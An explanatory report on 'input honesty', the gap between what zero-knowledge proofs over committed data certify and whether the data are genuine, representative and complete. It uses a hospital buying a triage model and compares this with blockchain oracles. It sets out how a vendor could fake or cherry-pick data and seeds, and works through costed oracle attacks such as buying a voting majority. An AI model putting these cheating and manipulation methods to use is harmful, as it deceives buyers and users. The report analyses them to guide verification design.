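# Input honesty: what proofs over committed data and evaluations cannot show, and what must supply it

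## What does a proof over committed data certify?

A cryptographic proof about a machine learning model lets the model's owner convince someone else that a stated computation ran correctly, without revealing the model or the data. In *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning*, Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) divide the field by the computation being proved: training (the declared procedure produced these weights from the committed data), testing (the declared test produced this score) and inference (the declared model produced this answer). Demand for such proofs comes from closed commercial models. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) point out that outsiders mostly have to take a developer's benchmark results at face value.

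Calling a dataset "committed" means only that the company can no longer change it. Whether the data are what the company says they are is a separate question, which this report calls input honesty.

### The hospital and the vendor

Suppose a hospital wants to buy a triage model. The model takes what a nurse enters when a patient arrives at the emergency department (age, pulse, temperature, complaint) and labels the patient urgent or not urgent. Its behaviour is determined by its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The vendor keeps the weights secret because they are the product, and the training data secret because they are medical records. It claims that the model was trained on 200,000 real emergency visits, and that it gives the right label for 94% of an audit set of 2,000 further visits that the vendor kept for testing. The hospital cannot inspect either set. In cryptographic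 terms, the vendor is the prover and the hospital is the verifier.

The vendor first commits to a message m by drawing a random string r, computing c = Commit(m; r) and publishing c. In *On the Foundations of Cryptography*, Goldreich (2019) compares a commitment to a locked box: the sender hands over the box now and the key later, if at all. The scheme is hiding if c reveals nothing about m. It is binding if nobody can feasibly open the same c to a different message. The random string is needed for hiding, since without it the hospital could guess a record, compute its commitment and check whether it matched c.

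For large datasets, cryptographers use hash functions, which turn a string of any length into a short one so that nobody can feasibly find two strings with the same result. A Merkle tree hashes each record separately, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one string is left. This string, called the root, is the commitment. To open one record out of 200,000, the vendor shows that record and the 18 hashes that connect it to the root. The other records stay hidden as long as the vendor added a random string to each record before hashing it.

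A zero-knowledge proof involves a public statement x and a witness w that only the prover has. A fixed relation R determines which pairs (x, w) count as correct. The prover convinces the verifier that it knows some w for which (x, w) satisfies R, and the verifier learns nothing else about w. Soundness means that a prover cannot get a false statement accepted, except with negligible probability.

An early protocol by Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, described in Goldreich's survey, shows how someone can prove a statement without revealing the evidence for it. The public statement is a graph, a set of dots with lines between some of them. The witness is a way to colour the dots with three colours so that no line joins two dots of the same colour. In each round, the prover shuffles the three colours at random and puts the colour of each dot in its own envelope. The verifier picks a line at random,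 and the prover opens the envelopes for the two dots it joins. If the colours match, the verifier rejects. An honest prover always passes, and the verifier sees only two different colours, which carry no information after the shuffle. A prover without a valid colouring has at least one line joining two dots of the same colour, so if the graph has 100 lines, the verifier catches it with probability at least 1 in 100 per round. The probability that it survives 2,000 rounds is at most (1 − 1/100)^2000, about two in a billion.

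Any statement whose evidence a computer can check efficiently can be translated into a graph of this kind, so the method also covers "I trained this model on these data", though working systems use much faster constructions. The protocol does not check where the graph came from, and it would be just as sound if the prover had made the graph up.

### Two statements

The vendor's claims turn into two relations. The training statement reads: "I know data D and weights W, matching these commitments, such that W = Train(D, seed)." Spelled out:

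- Public: the commitments c_D and c_W, and the training program Train.
- Hidden: D, W, the seed (a number that fixes every random choice in training), and the random strings r_D and r_W.
- Relation: c_D = Commit(D; r_D), c_W = Commit(W; r_W), and W = Train(D, seed).

*ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) gives a relation of this form for XGBoost, a popular method that builds a model from many small decision trees.

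The score statement reads: "The committed model scores s on the committed audit set."

- Public: c_W, c_A and the score s.
- Hidden: W, the audit set A with its n pairs (x_i, y_i) of a case and its correct label, and the random strings r_W and r_A.
- Relation: c_W = Commit(W; r_W), c_A = Commit(A; r_A), and s is the fraction of the n cases for which the model with weights W returns y_i on input x_i.

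Because c_W appears in both, the model with the score is also the one with the training history. Published versions differ in detail. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026), the audit set is public and the relation requires an error rate no higher than a threshold. South and colleagues likewise prove each answer over public inputs and can then prove the aggregate. A public audit set at least lets the hospital read the cases, so the version with a hidden set is harder for the hospital, and it is the natural one when the cases are patients.

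Now go through the symbols.

| Symbol | What it is in the relation | What the hospital hopes it is |
|---|---|---|
| D | a string that opens c_D | 200,000 visits by real patients |
| W | the string that Train outputs on D | what a model learns from those visits |
| A | a string that opens c_A | a fair sample of the patients at its own door |
| y_i | one bit inside A | whether patient i really needed urgent care |
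| s | a fraction computed from W and A | how often the model will be right next month |

Nothing in the middle column refers to a real patient. Suppose the vendor never had records of 200,000 visits and instead wrote a program that makes up patients. The vendor commits to the invented dataset D′, runs Train on it, commits to the resulting weights W′ and produces a proof. All three equations of the training statement hold with D′ and W′ in place of D and W, so the proof verifies. The statement is true, so soundness, which protects against false statements, has not failed.

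The hospital also cannot detect invented data by studying the proof more closely. Suppose the invented dataset has the same size as a real one and yields the same score. Hiding means no feasible computation can distinguish a commitment to one from a commitment to the other, and zero knowledge means the rest of the exchange reveals nothing except that the statement is true. Unless it breaks the commitment scheme or the proof system, a test on the proof that flags the invented patients must therefore flag real ones just as often, up to a negligible difference. The vendor could enlarge the relation so that invented records fail, for instance by requiring the source hospital's signature on every record, but someone outside the proof has to provide those signatures.

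Cryptographers who work on these proofs know well that they do not establish that the input is honest. Luck and colleagues show that a provider can pass an accuracy audit by choosing its training data with the audit in mind, and they place the fault "upstream of anything" that the baseline protocol certifies. In *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness*, Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2026) explicitly assume that the committed dataset is authenticated, through outside authentication, trusted sources or further proofs, and they exclude a provider that forges it from their threat model. They say this assumption is consistent with existing work on proofs of training. The assumption is reasonable in cryptography, provided that the buyer of the certificate is told about it.

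### Genuine, representative, complete

Input honesty comes apart into three properties, and a dataset can have any of them without the others.

Data are genuine if they came from the claimed source and nobody invented or altered them. The made-up patients fail this test completely, but partial fabrication is more likely in practice. For example, if a buyer asks about children and the vendor has few records of children with sepsis, somebody at the vendor might write 400 plausible ones.

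Data are representative if they are distributed like the population the claim is about. Suppose all 2,000 audit visits are real but took place on weekday mornings at private clinics, while the hospital's emergency department fills up at night with older and sicker people. A score of 94% on the clinic patients can be correct and still provide little evidence about performance on the hospital's patients.

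Data are complete if nothing that belongs in them was left out. The vendor originally held 2,300 audit visits, ran the model on all of them, and quietly dropped 300 that it got wrong. Of the remaining 2,000 it gets 1,880 right, which is 94%. On the full set the figure would have been 1,880 out of 2,300, or about 82%. Each record in the smaller set is genuine, and the proof of the 94% is valid. (Papers on proof systems also use the word "completeness", for the unrelated property that a verifier accepts honest provers.)

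Dropping failures also makes a set less representative, so the properties often fail together. They still need separate names because different evidence bears on each. A signature on a record is evidence of where that record came from, but it doesn't show that 300 others are missing.

Records are also only one kind of input to the two relations. For a triage model, someone could falsify any of the following inputs, or choose them to suit their own interests.

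- Records: the vendor can invent visits, alter them, or enter the same one many times. It can also report a dataset other than the one it trained on, which is the case that *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) takes as its starting problem. A sound proof of training closes off that last option and leaves the others open.
- Labels: the visit is real and the word "urgent" is wrong. This needs no malice, since test sets contain errors anyway, as Tan and colleagues note. The ZKBoost protocol does check labels, in the sense that it verifies that each is 0 or 1.
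- Audit examples: the vendor can choose easy ones, or ones that it also trained on.
- Prompts: if the triage model is a language model, the instructions wrapped around each case are an input as well. A vendor can use careful wording in the audit and something cheaper at the bedside, unless the relation fixes the wording.
- Graders: when the model writes free text, some program or other model has to decide whether the answer was right. A lenient grader produces a high s with no arithmetic error anywhere. Even for plain accuracy, South and colleagues list the need to audit the code that calculates it among the costs of proving an aggregate score.
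- Starting weights: Train has to begin somewhere. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public trust that would license training data, requires that a developer should not start from weights already trained on a private dataset. Otherwise the proven run may be a thin layer over an undisclosed one.
- Random seeds: the vendor trains fifty models with fifty seeds and submits the one that happens to do best on the audit set. The equation W = Train(D, seed) holds for all fifty. One remedy, which *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* includes, is to make the trainer commit to the seed in advance.

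### An older result about inputs

The limit is older than proofs about neural networks. Secure multi-party computation lets several parties compute a function of their private inputs without revealing them to one another. For example, two firms could learn which of them bid higher and nothing else. Theorists define security by comparison with an ideal world in which every party gives an input to a fully trusted third party, who computes the function and returns the results. A real protocol is secure if a cheater can achieve only what he could also achieve in the ideal world.

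Goldreich (1998), in *Secure Multi-Party Computation*, says that no two-party protocol can prevent a party from refusing to take part, entering with an input other than its own, or quitting early. He writes that there is "no way to talk of the correct input to the protocol". His 2019 survey of the foundations of cryptography adds that in computations among many parties, too, each party may change its input before the protocol starts. Since a trusted third party could not stop this either, the definition of security does not treat it as a breach.

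This is more an observation about a limit of any definition than a theorem with a difficult proof. In the hospital's case, a notary whom both sides trust completely could replace the cryptography. The vendor gives him D, W, A and the seed. He reruns the training, recomputes the score, destroys the papers and reports that everything matches. He would report the same thing if the vendor had invented the patients. A zero-knowledge proof is a substitute for this notary, so we shouldn't expect it to certify more than he could.

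Goldreich's manuscript adds an exception in a footnote. If the other parties can verify a party's input, protocols can prevent substitution, so that the party must either join with its correct input or stay out. Most of what anyone can do about input honesty depends on this exception, so the hospital needs to know what would make the vendor's data verifiable to an outsider. In the ideal world, a party must also choose its substitute input without knowing the other party's, which rules out one kind of cheating that matters for tests. A hospital would benefit from this if it brought its own audit cases and withheld them until the vendor had committed to the weights, whereas in the workflow that Luck and colleagues criticise, the provider sees the audit set first.

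### What the proof does buy

Two guarantees remain, and a buyer who has neither is worse off.

A proof over committed data certifies that the computation was done correctly. If the committed model labels 1,840 of the 2,000 committed cases correctly, its score is 92%, and the vendor cannot get a claim of 94% accepted. Nor can the vendor write weights by hand and present them as the result of training, or skip part of the procedure, two of the shortcuts that Melissaris and colleagues give as reasons for building such proofs. The guarantee depends on the implementation. Proof systems use modular arithmetic, in which numbers that grow too large wrap around. Melissaris and colleagues warn that a dishonest prover could exploit this to make a bad model pass, so their protocol adds range checks. The protocol certifies a fixed-point version of XGBoost rather than the standard one, because floating-point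 results can vary between machines. On their three datasets, the fixed-point version's accuracy stays within 1% of the standard version's.

The other guarantee is that the data and the model cannot change afterwards. The commitment c_W lets the hospital check that the model at the bedside is the one that received the score. Under the scheme of South and colleagues, a user can pick any answer and challenge the provider to prove that weights with the same hash produced it. The commitment c_D fixes the training data. Suppose a patient comes to harm two years later and a court orders the vendor to disclose that data. The vendor must either open c_D to the same 200,000 records it trained on or openly refuse. It cannot substitute a tidier set, so any records it discloses will include the patients it made up, if there were any.

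## What did the blockchain oracle problem show about facts from outside a system?

Blockchain developers ran into the question of input honesty more than a decade ago and have tried several answers with real money at stake. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers, called nodes, each keep a full copy of. Some ledgers also contain smart contracts, programs that hold money and pay it out under fixed rules. Users don't need to trust any single node, because every node repeats every computation and rejects a ledger whose results differ from its own.

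This repetition is also why a contract cannot look up outside data. Suppose a contract pays a passenger $200 if a flight lands more than three hours late. If each node queried the airline's website, one might check at 14:00 and find a delay of 2 hours 55 minutes, while another checked at 14:10 and found 3 hours 5 minutes. The two nodes would record different owners for the $200, and the ledger would split into two versions. *Before Ethereum. The Origin and Evolution of Blockchain Oracles* (Caldarelli, 2023) reports that Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous inventor of Bitcoin, gave this reason in 2011 when a developer asked about outside data.

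Asking at the same moment wouldn't be enough either. Sztorc (2017) points out in *The Oracle Problem* that a node must be able to verify the whole history of the chain at any time. Asking Google today can confirm what it reports now but not what it reported yesterday, and in ten years the company may have changed its policies or closed.

To solve this, somebody can write the fact into the ledger as a signed message, so that all nodes compute on the same bytes, now and in ten years. An oracle is a service that supplies such messages. It ensures agreement, much as a commitment does for the vendor's dataset, but a false message triggers the $200 payment just as a true one does. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the smart-contract chain Ethereum, explained why better mathematics would not help: "there is no term in mathematical algorithms for something like the temperature in Berlin". Buterin (2014)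 adds in *SchellingCoin* that a thermometer does not remove the difficulty, since a person still has to decide which thermometers to trust.

Caldarelli traces the name "oracle" to Mike Hearn, an early Bitcoin developer, who added it to a wiki page in July 2011. In Hearn's example of a will, a grandfather locks up money that his grandson can spend only with a second signature. The oracle is a server that provides this signature once its records show that the grandfather has died. *Ethereum and Oracles* (Buterin, 2014) describes oracles as a group of N parties who jointly hold a contract's funds, any M of whom can release them. *Two thousand years of the oracle problem* (Caldarelli and Ornaghi, 2025) compares these services with Delphi and defines the oracle problem as the inability to know whether an oracle's information is authentic and unbiased. Engineers have done much better at showing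 that information is authentic than at showing that it is unbiased.

### Proving what a website sent

Many of the facts that contracts need are already on some website, but a recording of a visit to the site does not prove to a third party what the site sent. *DECO* (Zhang, Maram and colleagues, 2019) explains why. Secure websites use a protocol called TLS. When a customer connects to her bank, the bank identifies itself with a certificate, and the two sides agree on secret keys. The bank then attaches to each message a tag computed from the message and one of the keys. The customer has the same key, so she can check the tag, but she can also compute a valid tag for a message that the bank never sent.

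Town Crier, a 2016 system, fetches the page inside a trusted execution environment, which signs the result. This keeps the key away from the customer, but the verifier has to trust the hardware. TLSNotary relies on a notary who takes part in the session. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues objected that TLSNotary worked only with outdated versions of TLS and gave users no privacy from the notary.

Their own system, DECO, needs neither special hardware nor help from the website. The customer is the prover, and she and the verifier together play the part of a single browser:

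1. **Handshake.** The website has a secret number s_S and publishes Y_S = s_S·G, where G is a fixed public point on an elliptic curve. The verifier picks a secret s_V and the prover picks a secret s_P. The prover sends the website (s_P + s_V)·G, which looks like an ordinary browser's message. The website computes the shared secret Z = s_S·(s_P + s_V)·G. The prover can compute only s_P·Y_S and the verifier only s_V·Y_S. These two shares add up to Z, but neither party knows Z alone. From their shares they jointly derive the tag key, again so that each holds one part.
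2. **Query.** The prover asks for her data. Since neither party has the whole tag key, they compute the tag on her request by secure two-party computation, and the verifier does not learn what she asked.
3. **Commitment.** The encrypted reply arrives, and the prover sends it to the verifier.
4. **Release of the key.** Only now does the verifier hand over its part of the tag key. The prover can check the tags, but it is too late to forge any.
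5. **Proof.** She proves in zero knowledge that the reply satisfies some statement, for instance that her balance exceeds $1,000.

In tests with TLS 1.2 over a long-distance connection, the handshake took 2.85 seconds and the joint computation for the query took 2.52. Generating the proofs took another 3 to 13 seconds, depending on the application.

DECO lets a verifier confirm that a particular website sent a particular reply in a particular session. It assumes that the server is honest. The formal definition treats the server's reply as the ground truth, so the security proof doesn't cover a bank that publishes a false balance. DECO also assumes that the verifier doesn't help the prover, because together they hold the whole key and can forge any reply. Smart contracts can't take part in such a protocol, so outside oracle nodes must act as their verifiers. The difficulty of producing a false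 report therefore depends on who wants it. An outsider must break the cryptography, a customer must bribe the verifier, and the website's owner only needs to edit a page.

An honest server can send text that is misleading out of context. Zhang and colleagues describe a customer, Bob, who writes a message to his bank's customer service containing the text "balance: $5000" and then opens his own messages in the same session. The bank's server sends him that text, so if Bob reveals only that fragment, he has authentic evidence for a false claim. DECO prevents this by requiring him to prove where the fragment appears in the page's structure.

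Oraclize, an early oracle service, offered evidence that it had passed on a website's data unaltered. Such evidence can show that data is authentic, but not that it is true. The company at first called it an "honesty proof" but, according to Caldarelli, soon dropped the name because it could not control the source's reliability and the name could raise false expectations.

### Many reporters

A contract can use several reporters to avoid depending on one. Orisi, a Bitcoin project from 2014, let two people who made a bet choose a set of independent oracles, on the theory that bribing more than half of them would be hard. Chainlink is the best-known network of this kind today. *Cognitive oracles* (Esposito, Bruschi and Sciuto, 2026) describes it as a market in which nodes compete to supply data, with reputation scores and payments as incentives.

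A natural way to combine numerical reports is to take the median. Suppose 21 nodes report a price and the contract uses the 11th lowest. If ten nodes lie, they cannot fill the lowest eleven places, so at least one honest report is at or below the median. Likewise, at least one is at or above it. Ten liars can therefore move the result only within the range of the honest reports, however extreme their own numbers are. Eleven liars can move it outside that range.

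A node that lies alone risks its reputation, and with it future fees. Sztorc doubts that this deterrent is stable. Lying is profitable when the gain today exceeds the present value of those fees. The gain jumps if a market suddenly becomes popular, and the fees shrink if competitors arrive. A reporter who plans to retire has little reason to care about future fees.

Taking the median also works only if the honest nodes read a sound source. In October 2022, someone pushed up the market price of a token and borrowed against its inflated value on Mango Markets, a trading and lending platform. The oracle correctly relayed the price at which the token was trading. *Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction* (2026) puts the platform's loss at over $110 million and lists the case as oracle manipulation. *SoK* (2021), a survey of decentralised finance that predates the attack,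 has a better term for this pattern, "market manipulation", which it separates from tampering with the oracle itself.

Adding more honest reporters would not have helped Mango as long as they all read the same market. Defences have to make the market price expensive to move. *SoK* explains that shifting the price of a widely traded asset costs more than shifting that of a thinly traded one, and that averaging the price over time forces the attacker to keep it up for longer. It advises against using quotes from automated exchanges that an attacker can shift for an instant at almost no cost. *From Means to Medians* (2025) cites a count by Chainalysis, a blockchain analytics firm, of $403.2 million lost in 41 oracle manipulation attacks in 2022.

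### Voting with money at stake

When a question has no data feed, a contract can let people vote on the answer. Buterin's SchellingCoin post gave an early design. In one block, each participant submits a hash of an answer. In the next block, participants reveal their answers, and the protocol discards any that don't match their hashes. It then sorts the rest, reports the median as the fact, and pays everyone whose answer lies between the 25th and 75th percentiles.

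The design relies on the economist Thomas Schelling's observation that people who must coordinate without talking settle on whichever option stands out. For most factual questions the truth stands out, so a voter who expects others to report it does best by reporting it too. *A Study of Blockchain Oracles* (2020) objects that the scheme rewards voters for predicting each other's votes, so that the oracle creates a truth by consensus instead of transferring one from outside. If voters expect a popular error to win, the payment rule gives them a reason to report it.

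Later designs added penalties. In Truthcoin, which Sztorc began in 2013, voters stake tokens and lose some of them in proportion to how far their answers are from the consensus. Augur, a prediction market on Ethereum, started from a loose version of that design, according to *Get the facts, hard-fork all the things*, an essay on letting a chain split when its users disagree about a fact. All these systems make it hard for a minority to set the answer, but they assume that the majority would lose more than it gained by lying.

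An example shows when that assumption fails. Suppose a prediction market asks whether a candidate won an election, and she did. Contracts that pay $30 million if the answer is "no" are almost worthless, so an attacker buys them all for $1 million. The oracle has 10 million voting tokens that trade at $2 each, and every holder votes. If buying tokens doesn't drive up the price, the attacker can get just over half of them for about $10 million, vote "no" and collect $30 million. Even if the false result makes the tokens worthless the next day, the attacker still makes about 30 − 1 − 10 = $19 million.

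In general, let V be the payout from the false answer, b the price of the contracts that pay it, C the cost of a voting majority and d the fraction of the tokens' value that the attack destroys. Lying pays when

V − b > d × C.

Penalizing voters who disagree with the consensus doesn't change this, because the attacker's majority determines the consensus and the honest voters are penalized. Low turnout makes the attack cheaper. If the holders of only 2 million tokens usually vote, the attacker can outvote them by spending about $4 million on slightly more than 2 million tokens from holders who don't vote.

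The price of the tokens protects the oracle, and that price depends on fees. If voters together earn F dollars a year and investors discount future income at a rate r, all the tokens are worth about F/r and a majority costs F/(2r). To protect a $30 million contract at r = 10%, the oracle must collect at least $6 million a year. Sztorc argues that rival oracles will push fees down, and that tokens that earn nothing are worth nothing, which makes it trivial to buy them all and attack. He also states that the gain from a false report is at least the amount of money the oracle controls.

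An attacker may not need to buy the tokens. Buterin noted that, in theory, someone with 1% of the votes could announce a false answer and promise a tiny bonus to everyone who joins in, making the lie slightly more attractive than the truth. He thought this absurd in practice because people would struggle to coordinate on it, but he thought a coalition with 49% could probably break the system.

UMA, the oracle behind the prediction market Polymarket, is designed to avoid votes. Someone proposes an answer and posts a deposit. If nobody disputes the answer during a waiting period, it stands. On Polymarket, a first dispute can start a new round, and a later one can send the question to a vote of UMA's token holders. Someone who proposes a false answer therefore loses the deposit only if somebody disputes it. Forcing a false answer through a dispute takes a voting majority, as in the example above.

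*Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026) counts 159,447 proposals and 1,604 disputes in blockchain records, or about one dispute per hundred proposals. This rate doesn't measure how many answers were wrong, because it leaves out false answers that nobody noticed and doesn't show whether the voters got the disputed ones right.

The same records show that the question can change. Nechepurenko finds 1,549 clarifications in which a market's creator added to its rules. When he matches clarifications to individual requests for an answer, 83% of the matches fall after the request was made and before anyone proposed an answer. Someone who traded on the original wording may have bet on a slightly different question from the one the oracle settled.

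### Oracles in 2026

Recent designs have moved back towards known parties and human judgement. A newer version of UMA's oracle lets a market's operator restrict who may propose answers. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) recommends that AI systems and human overseers settle questions together rather than alone.

Esposito and colleagues built the oracle that comes closest to the hospital's situation. A landowner claims carbon credits for a reforested plot and submits satellite images of it. A machine learning classifier checks whether the vegetation has survived, and a cryptographic proof shows that the classifier ran correctly on those images. Users who disagree with the result can appeal to a jury. The vendor offers the hospital the same kind of proof. Esposito and colleagues still require signed images with a place and a time,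 because the proof would also be valid for images of someone else's forest.

A signature on a measurement doesn't help if someone has tampered with the thing measured. Buyers of soil carbon credits pay for the carbon that a sensor finds in the ground, and *Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction* notes that drying out the site shifts the readings. The sensor works properly and the oracle relays its output faithfully. The paper calls this source manipulation and proposes to detect it with several types of sensor. Write the reading of sensor i as

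y_i = θ + a_i × m + noise,

where θ is the true carbon content, m is the amount of manipulation and a_i is how strongly that type of sensor responds to it. Suppose two sensors have a_1 = 1 and a_2 = 3 and read 2.5 and 3.5. Ignoring noise, the only solution is m = 0.5 and θ = 2. If both had a = 1, both would read 2.5, and no calculation could distinguish an honest site with θ = 2.5 from a dried one with θ = 2. The method therefore needs sensors that react differently, and somebody has to know by how much. The paper states its condition for one direction of manipulation only.

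### How far the comparison reaches

The distinction between an authentic source and a true statement applies equally to the vendor's data. Suppose the vendor proves, with DECO or with signatures, that all 200,000 visits came from the servers of a real hospital group. That would rule out patients the vendor made up on its own computers, but not a nurse who typed the wrong pulse or a hospital employee who entered false visits for a fee.

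The weekday clinic patients in the earlier example were real, and so was the price that the oracle relayed to Mango in 2022. In both cases, someone with an interest in the result chose the conditions under which others would measure it. Checking whether the results were reported honestly cannot detect this.

The methods that oracles use against lying reporters transfer much less well, because most of them work only if the public can see the answer. UMA can leave 99% of proposals undisputed because anyone who follows the news can spot a wrong election result and object. If the vendor posted a $1 million deposit behind the claim that its patients are real and invited challenges, nobody outside the company would know whether to challenge, because nobody outside has seen the records. The deposit would be safe whether or not the claim was true. A vote has the same weakness, because the truth stands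 out to voters only if they can observe it. Without access to the records, they would be guessing what other voters guess.

A dataset also has no single right value, so there is no median of datasets to take. Twenty-one honest nodes should report nearly the same price, but two honest vendors would collect different sets of 200,000 visits, and both sets could be genuine and representative. Labels are a partial exception. Five doctors can independently judge whether patient i needed urgent care, and taking the majority answer protects against two careless or dishonest doctors. But the doctors have to read the record first, and the vendor keeps it secret, so someone would have to arrange access under agreed terms.

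In another respect the hospital has an easier task than a blockchain. Oracle designers choose to avoid relying on any trusted party. *Can Artificial Intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?* (2025) defines the oracle problem as the contradiction between that goal and the need for trusted input. Sztorc remarks that the solution is easy outside the blockchain world, and that anonymous internet users escape the punishments that deter people elsewhere. The hospital can identify and sue its vendor, and can insist on a named auditor who could lose their licence. So the failures of anonymous token voting are weak evidence against auditors. A named auditor can still take a bribe, but the hospital can set a penalty by contract that nobody can escape by buying half the votes.

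## What does a proof of training leave open about the training data?

A proof of training bears on the first of the vendor's two claims, that the triage model was trained on 200,000 real emergency visits. Research on such proofs is recent, and the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) credits Garg and colleagues with formulating the idea. It explains that training is much harder to prove than a single answer from a finished model, because training runs for a long time, carries its state from step to step and often involves random choices. Garg's group worked with logistic regression, a simple model that turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability.

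*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) extends proofs of training to modern neural networks. It describes its protocol, ZkAudit, as the first fully private training scheme that withstands malicious parties and works on realistic datasets.

### ZkAudit step by step

With the vendor as the prover, ZkAudit would work like this:

1. The vendor commits to each visit separately, sorts the 200,000 commitments as a dictionary sorts words, and posts the list. Everyone can now see how many records there are, but not what they contain.
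2. It takes random bits from a public, timestamped source and uses them to fix the order in which training goes through the visits.
3. Training starts from random weights or from a public model. The program takes a small batch of visits, works out how a small change to each weight would reduce the error on that batch, and moves the weights slightly in that direction. For every batch, the vendor proves in zero knowledge that the new weights follow from the old weights and the committed visits.
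4. The vendor publishes these proofs and a commitment to the final weights.
5. Later, the hospital can send an audit function F, which is any program that takes the data and the weights as input. The vendor runs F and publishes the output, with a proof that it used the same committed data and weights.

The third step took most of the engineering. Proof systems calculate with whole numbers, so ZkAudit multiplies every value by a scale factor and rounds. Suppose a weight should move by 1.7 units. Cutting off the fraction turns this into 1 and loses much of the move, and training consists of a great many small moves. ZkAudit therefore rounds to the nearest unit. To prove that b is a/c rounded, the vendor shows that some remainder r satisfies

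2a + c = 2c × b + r, with 0 ≤ r < 2c.

For a = 17 and c = 10, this gives 44 = 20 × 2 + 4, so b = 2. When Waiwitlikhit and colleagues replaced rounding with plain integer division, three image models lost 9.6 to 11.3 percentage points of accuracy.

Proving one training step on a single image took 328 seconds at the finest scale timed, and checking the proof took about ten milliseconds. On a medical dataset of 15,557 skin images, a model trained this way reached 38.5% accuracy, against 39.0% with ordinary arithmetic. The cheapest proven training run within 1% of ordinary accuracy cost an estimated $282 in rented computing. A false step could in principle pass the check, and the chance of this adds up over millions of steps. That reduces the proof system's 128 bits of security by about 25, which still leaves the total chance negligible.

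None of this constrains what the vendor commits to in the first step. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues list as a major limitation that ZkAudit does not protect against data poisoning, in which an attacker manipulates the data. Research on poisoning usually assumes an outside attacker who slips bad records into an honest developer's dataset. Luck and colleagues point out that in certification the provider itself is the attacker, so it can replace the whole dataset.

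In an appendix, ZkAudit describes a possible audit of Twitter in which the auditor must also be convinced that the input data are valid and that the company converted them correctly into the model's format. To show that the data are valid, it suggests vSQL, a method for verifying answers to database queries. This would help only if someone other than the company vouched for the database.

### What newer systems change

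Later systems have mostly made proofs more efficient or extended them to other models. ZKBoost, the protocol for XGBoost by Melissaris and colleagues, is the closest fit for triage records, which are tables of numbers and categories. Because the committed model includes the finished decision trees, the prover can start from them instead of rerunning the training. It then shows where each record ends up, that the error sums at each branch are right, and that each branch uses the best available split. The prover can also work on many trees in parallel.

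For 100 trees and about 30,000 records of credit card customers, the proof took 22 minutes over a fast network and 38 minutes over a slower one. The two sides exchanged 61 gigabytes. The hospital would have to take part itself, because the protocol is interactive and doesn't produce a proof that anyone can check later.

Melissaris and colleagues say that combining a proof of training with proofs about "data-compliance constraints" prevents providers from arbitrarily manipulating data. Whether it does depends on the constraint. If a census office published a fingerprint of its dataset, a company could prove that its committed records match the office's exactly, and it could no longer add invented ones. A rule that every patient's pulse must lie between 20 and 250 doesn't tie the data to an outside source, so invented records can satisfy it.

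Proving the training of large language models is still slow. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reviews the current systems. One of them, VeriLoRA, proves steps of a form of fine-tuning that changes only a small add-on to the model. For models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, proving a step takes two to four minutes on one data-centre processor, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Proving 1,000 steps would take between 34 and 69 hours. According to Xia and colleagues, proofs of this type certify that each step ran on the committed data and weights, and ZkAudit's proofs also certify no more than that.

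Another approach leaves the training run out of the statement being proved. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the trainer commits to a finished language model, an auditor then picks texts, and the trainer proves how well the model does on them. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the main operations took 131 seconds to prove, regardless of how long training had lasted, though the components were timed separately and not as a complete proof. The statement doesn't cover the training data, so the trainer could have used anything. A hospital may well prefer this kind of evidence, but this evidence cannot support the claim about 200,000 real visits.

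*Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) presents Arc, a framework that separates the owners of the data from whoever trains the model. Suppose five hospitals supply records for a joint model. Each commits to its records and signs the list of commitments. A client who later questions one of the model's answers can start an audit, for which each hospital must supply the same records again. If a hospital supplies different records, the protocol identifies that hospital.

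This makes the audit consistent with the training, but it doesn't make the records true. Arc's security also assumes that at least one of the parties who supply inputs or receive outputs is honest. One company could control all the data owners, the training computers and the model, and then produce a dataset and a matching model on its own. The formal security definition by Lycklama and colleagues explicitly allows such a pair. In the hospital's case, the vendor plays all these roles.

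### Questions about hidden data

ZkAudit's audit functions let buyers ask questions about training data they cannot see. In its copyright audit, a program converts every training image into a list of numbers, called features, so that similar images get similar lists. The program compares these lists with the one for a copyright holder's image, and the provider proves that none of the training images is similar. For a dataset of 1,020 flower pictures, this audit cost $108, or about ten cents per picture.

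Such an audit depends on the list of protected works, the program that extracts the features and the threshold for similarity. Suppose the threshold is 0.9, and a cropped and recoloured copy of a protected photograph scores 0.85. The audit finds no match, and the proof is still valid. The same happens if the photograph isn't on the list. The audit can therefore establish only that no committed picture was too similar to a picture on a particular list. It can't establish that a dataset "contains no copyrighted work", because nobody has a complete list of copyrighted works.

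The answer is most useful when the person asking supplies the list. A photographer who submits her own 50 pictures knows that they are genuine and that none is missing. The vendor can't use a copy in the proven run and leave it out of the commitment, because that run reads only committed records. But if the run started from a public model, the audit doesn't cover the pictures used to train that model.

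Labels are a harder problem, because the vendor wrote them or had them written. Suppose the hospital asks what share of the visits are by children. F counts the records with an age under 18 and returns 12%, or 24,000 visits. The vendor might have had only 4,000 such visits and changed the age in another 20,000. The count is still correct for the committed records. A better audit function could check ages against body weight or blood pressure, which would catch careless changes. The vendor also has a reason not to change the ages, since it has to train on the false ones, and this may make the model worse for real children.

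An audit function can check some things without any outside reference, such as whether two records are identical or whether a patient's discharge is dated before their arrival. But the vendor has to agree to each check. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues note that a provider may refuse an audit that would reveal the training data, and a small provider of medical data could object to detailed checks on that ground.

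### Seeds and order

A vendor can train fifty models with different seeds and submit the best one. Because the seed usually also determines how the records are shuffled, the vendor can try different record orders this way too. Developers don't normally worry about this in ordinary training, because they have no reason to deceive themselves. Researchers have found that deliberately choosing the seed or order can change how a model treats particular cases, even when every training step passes verification.

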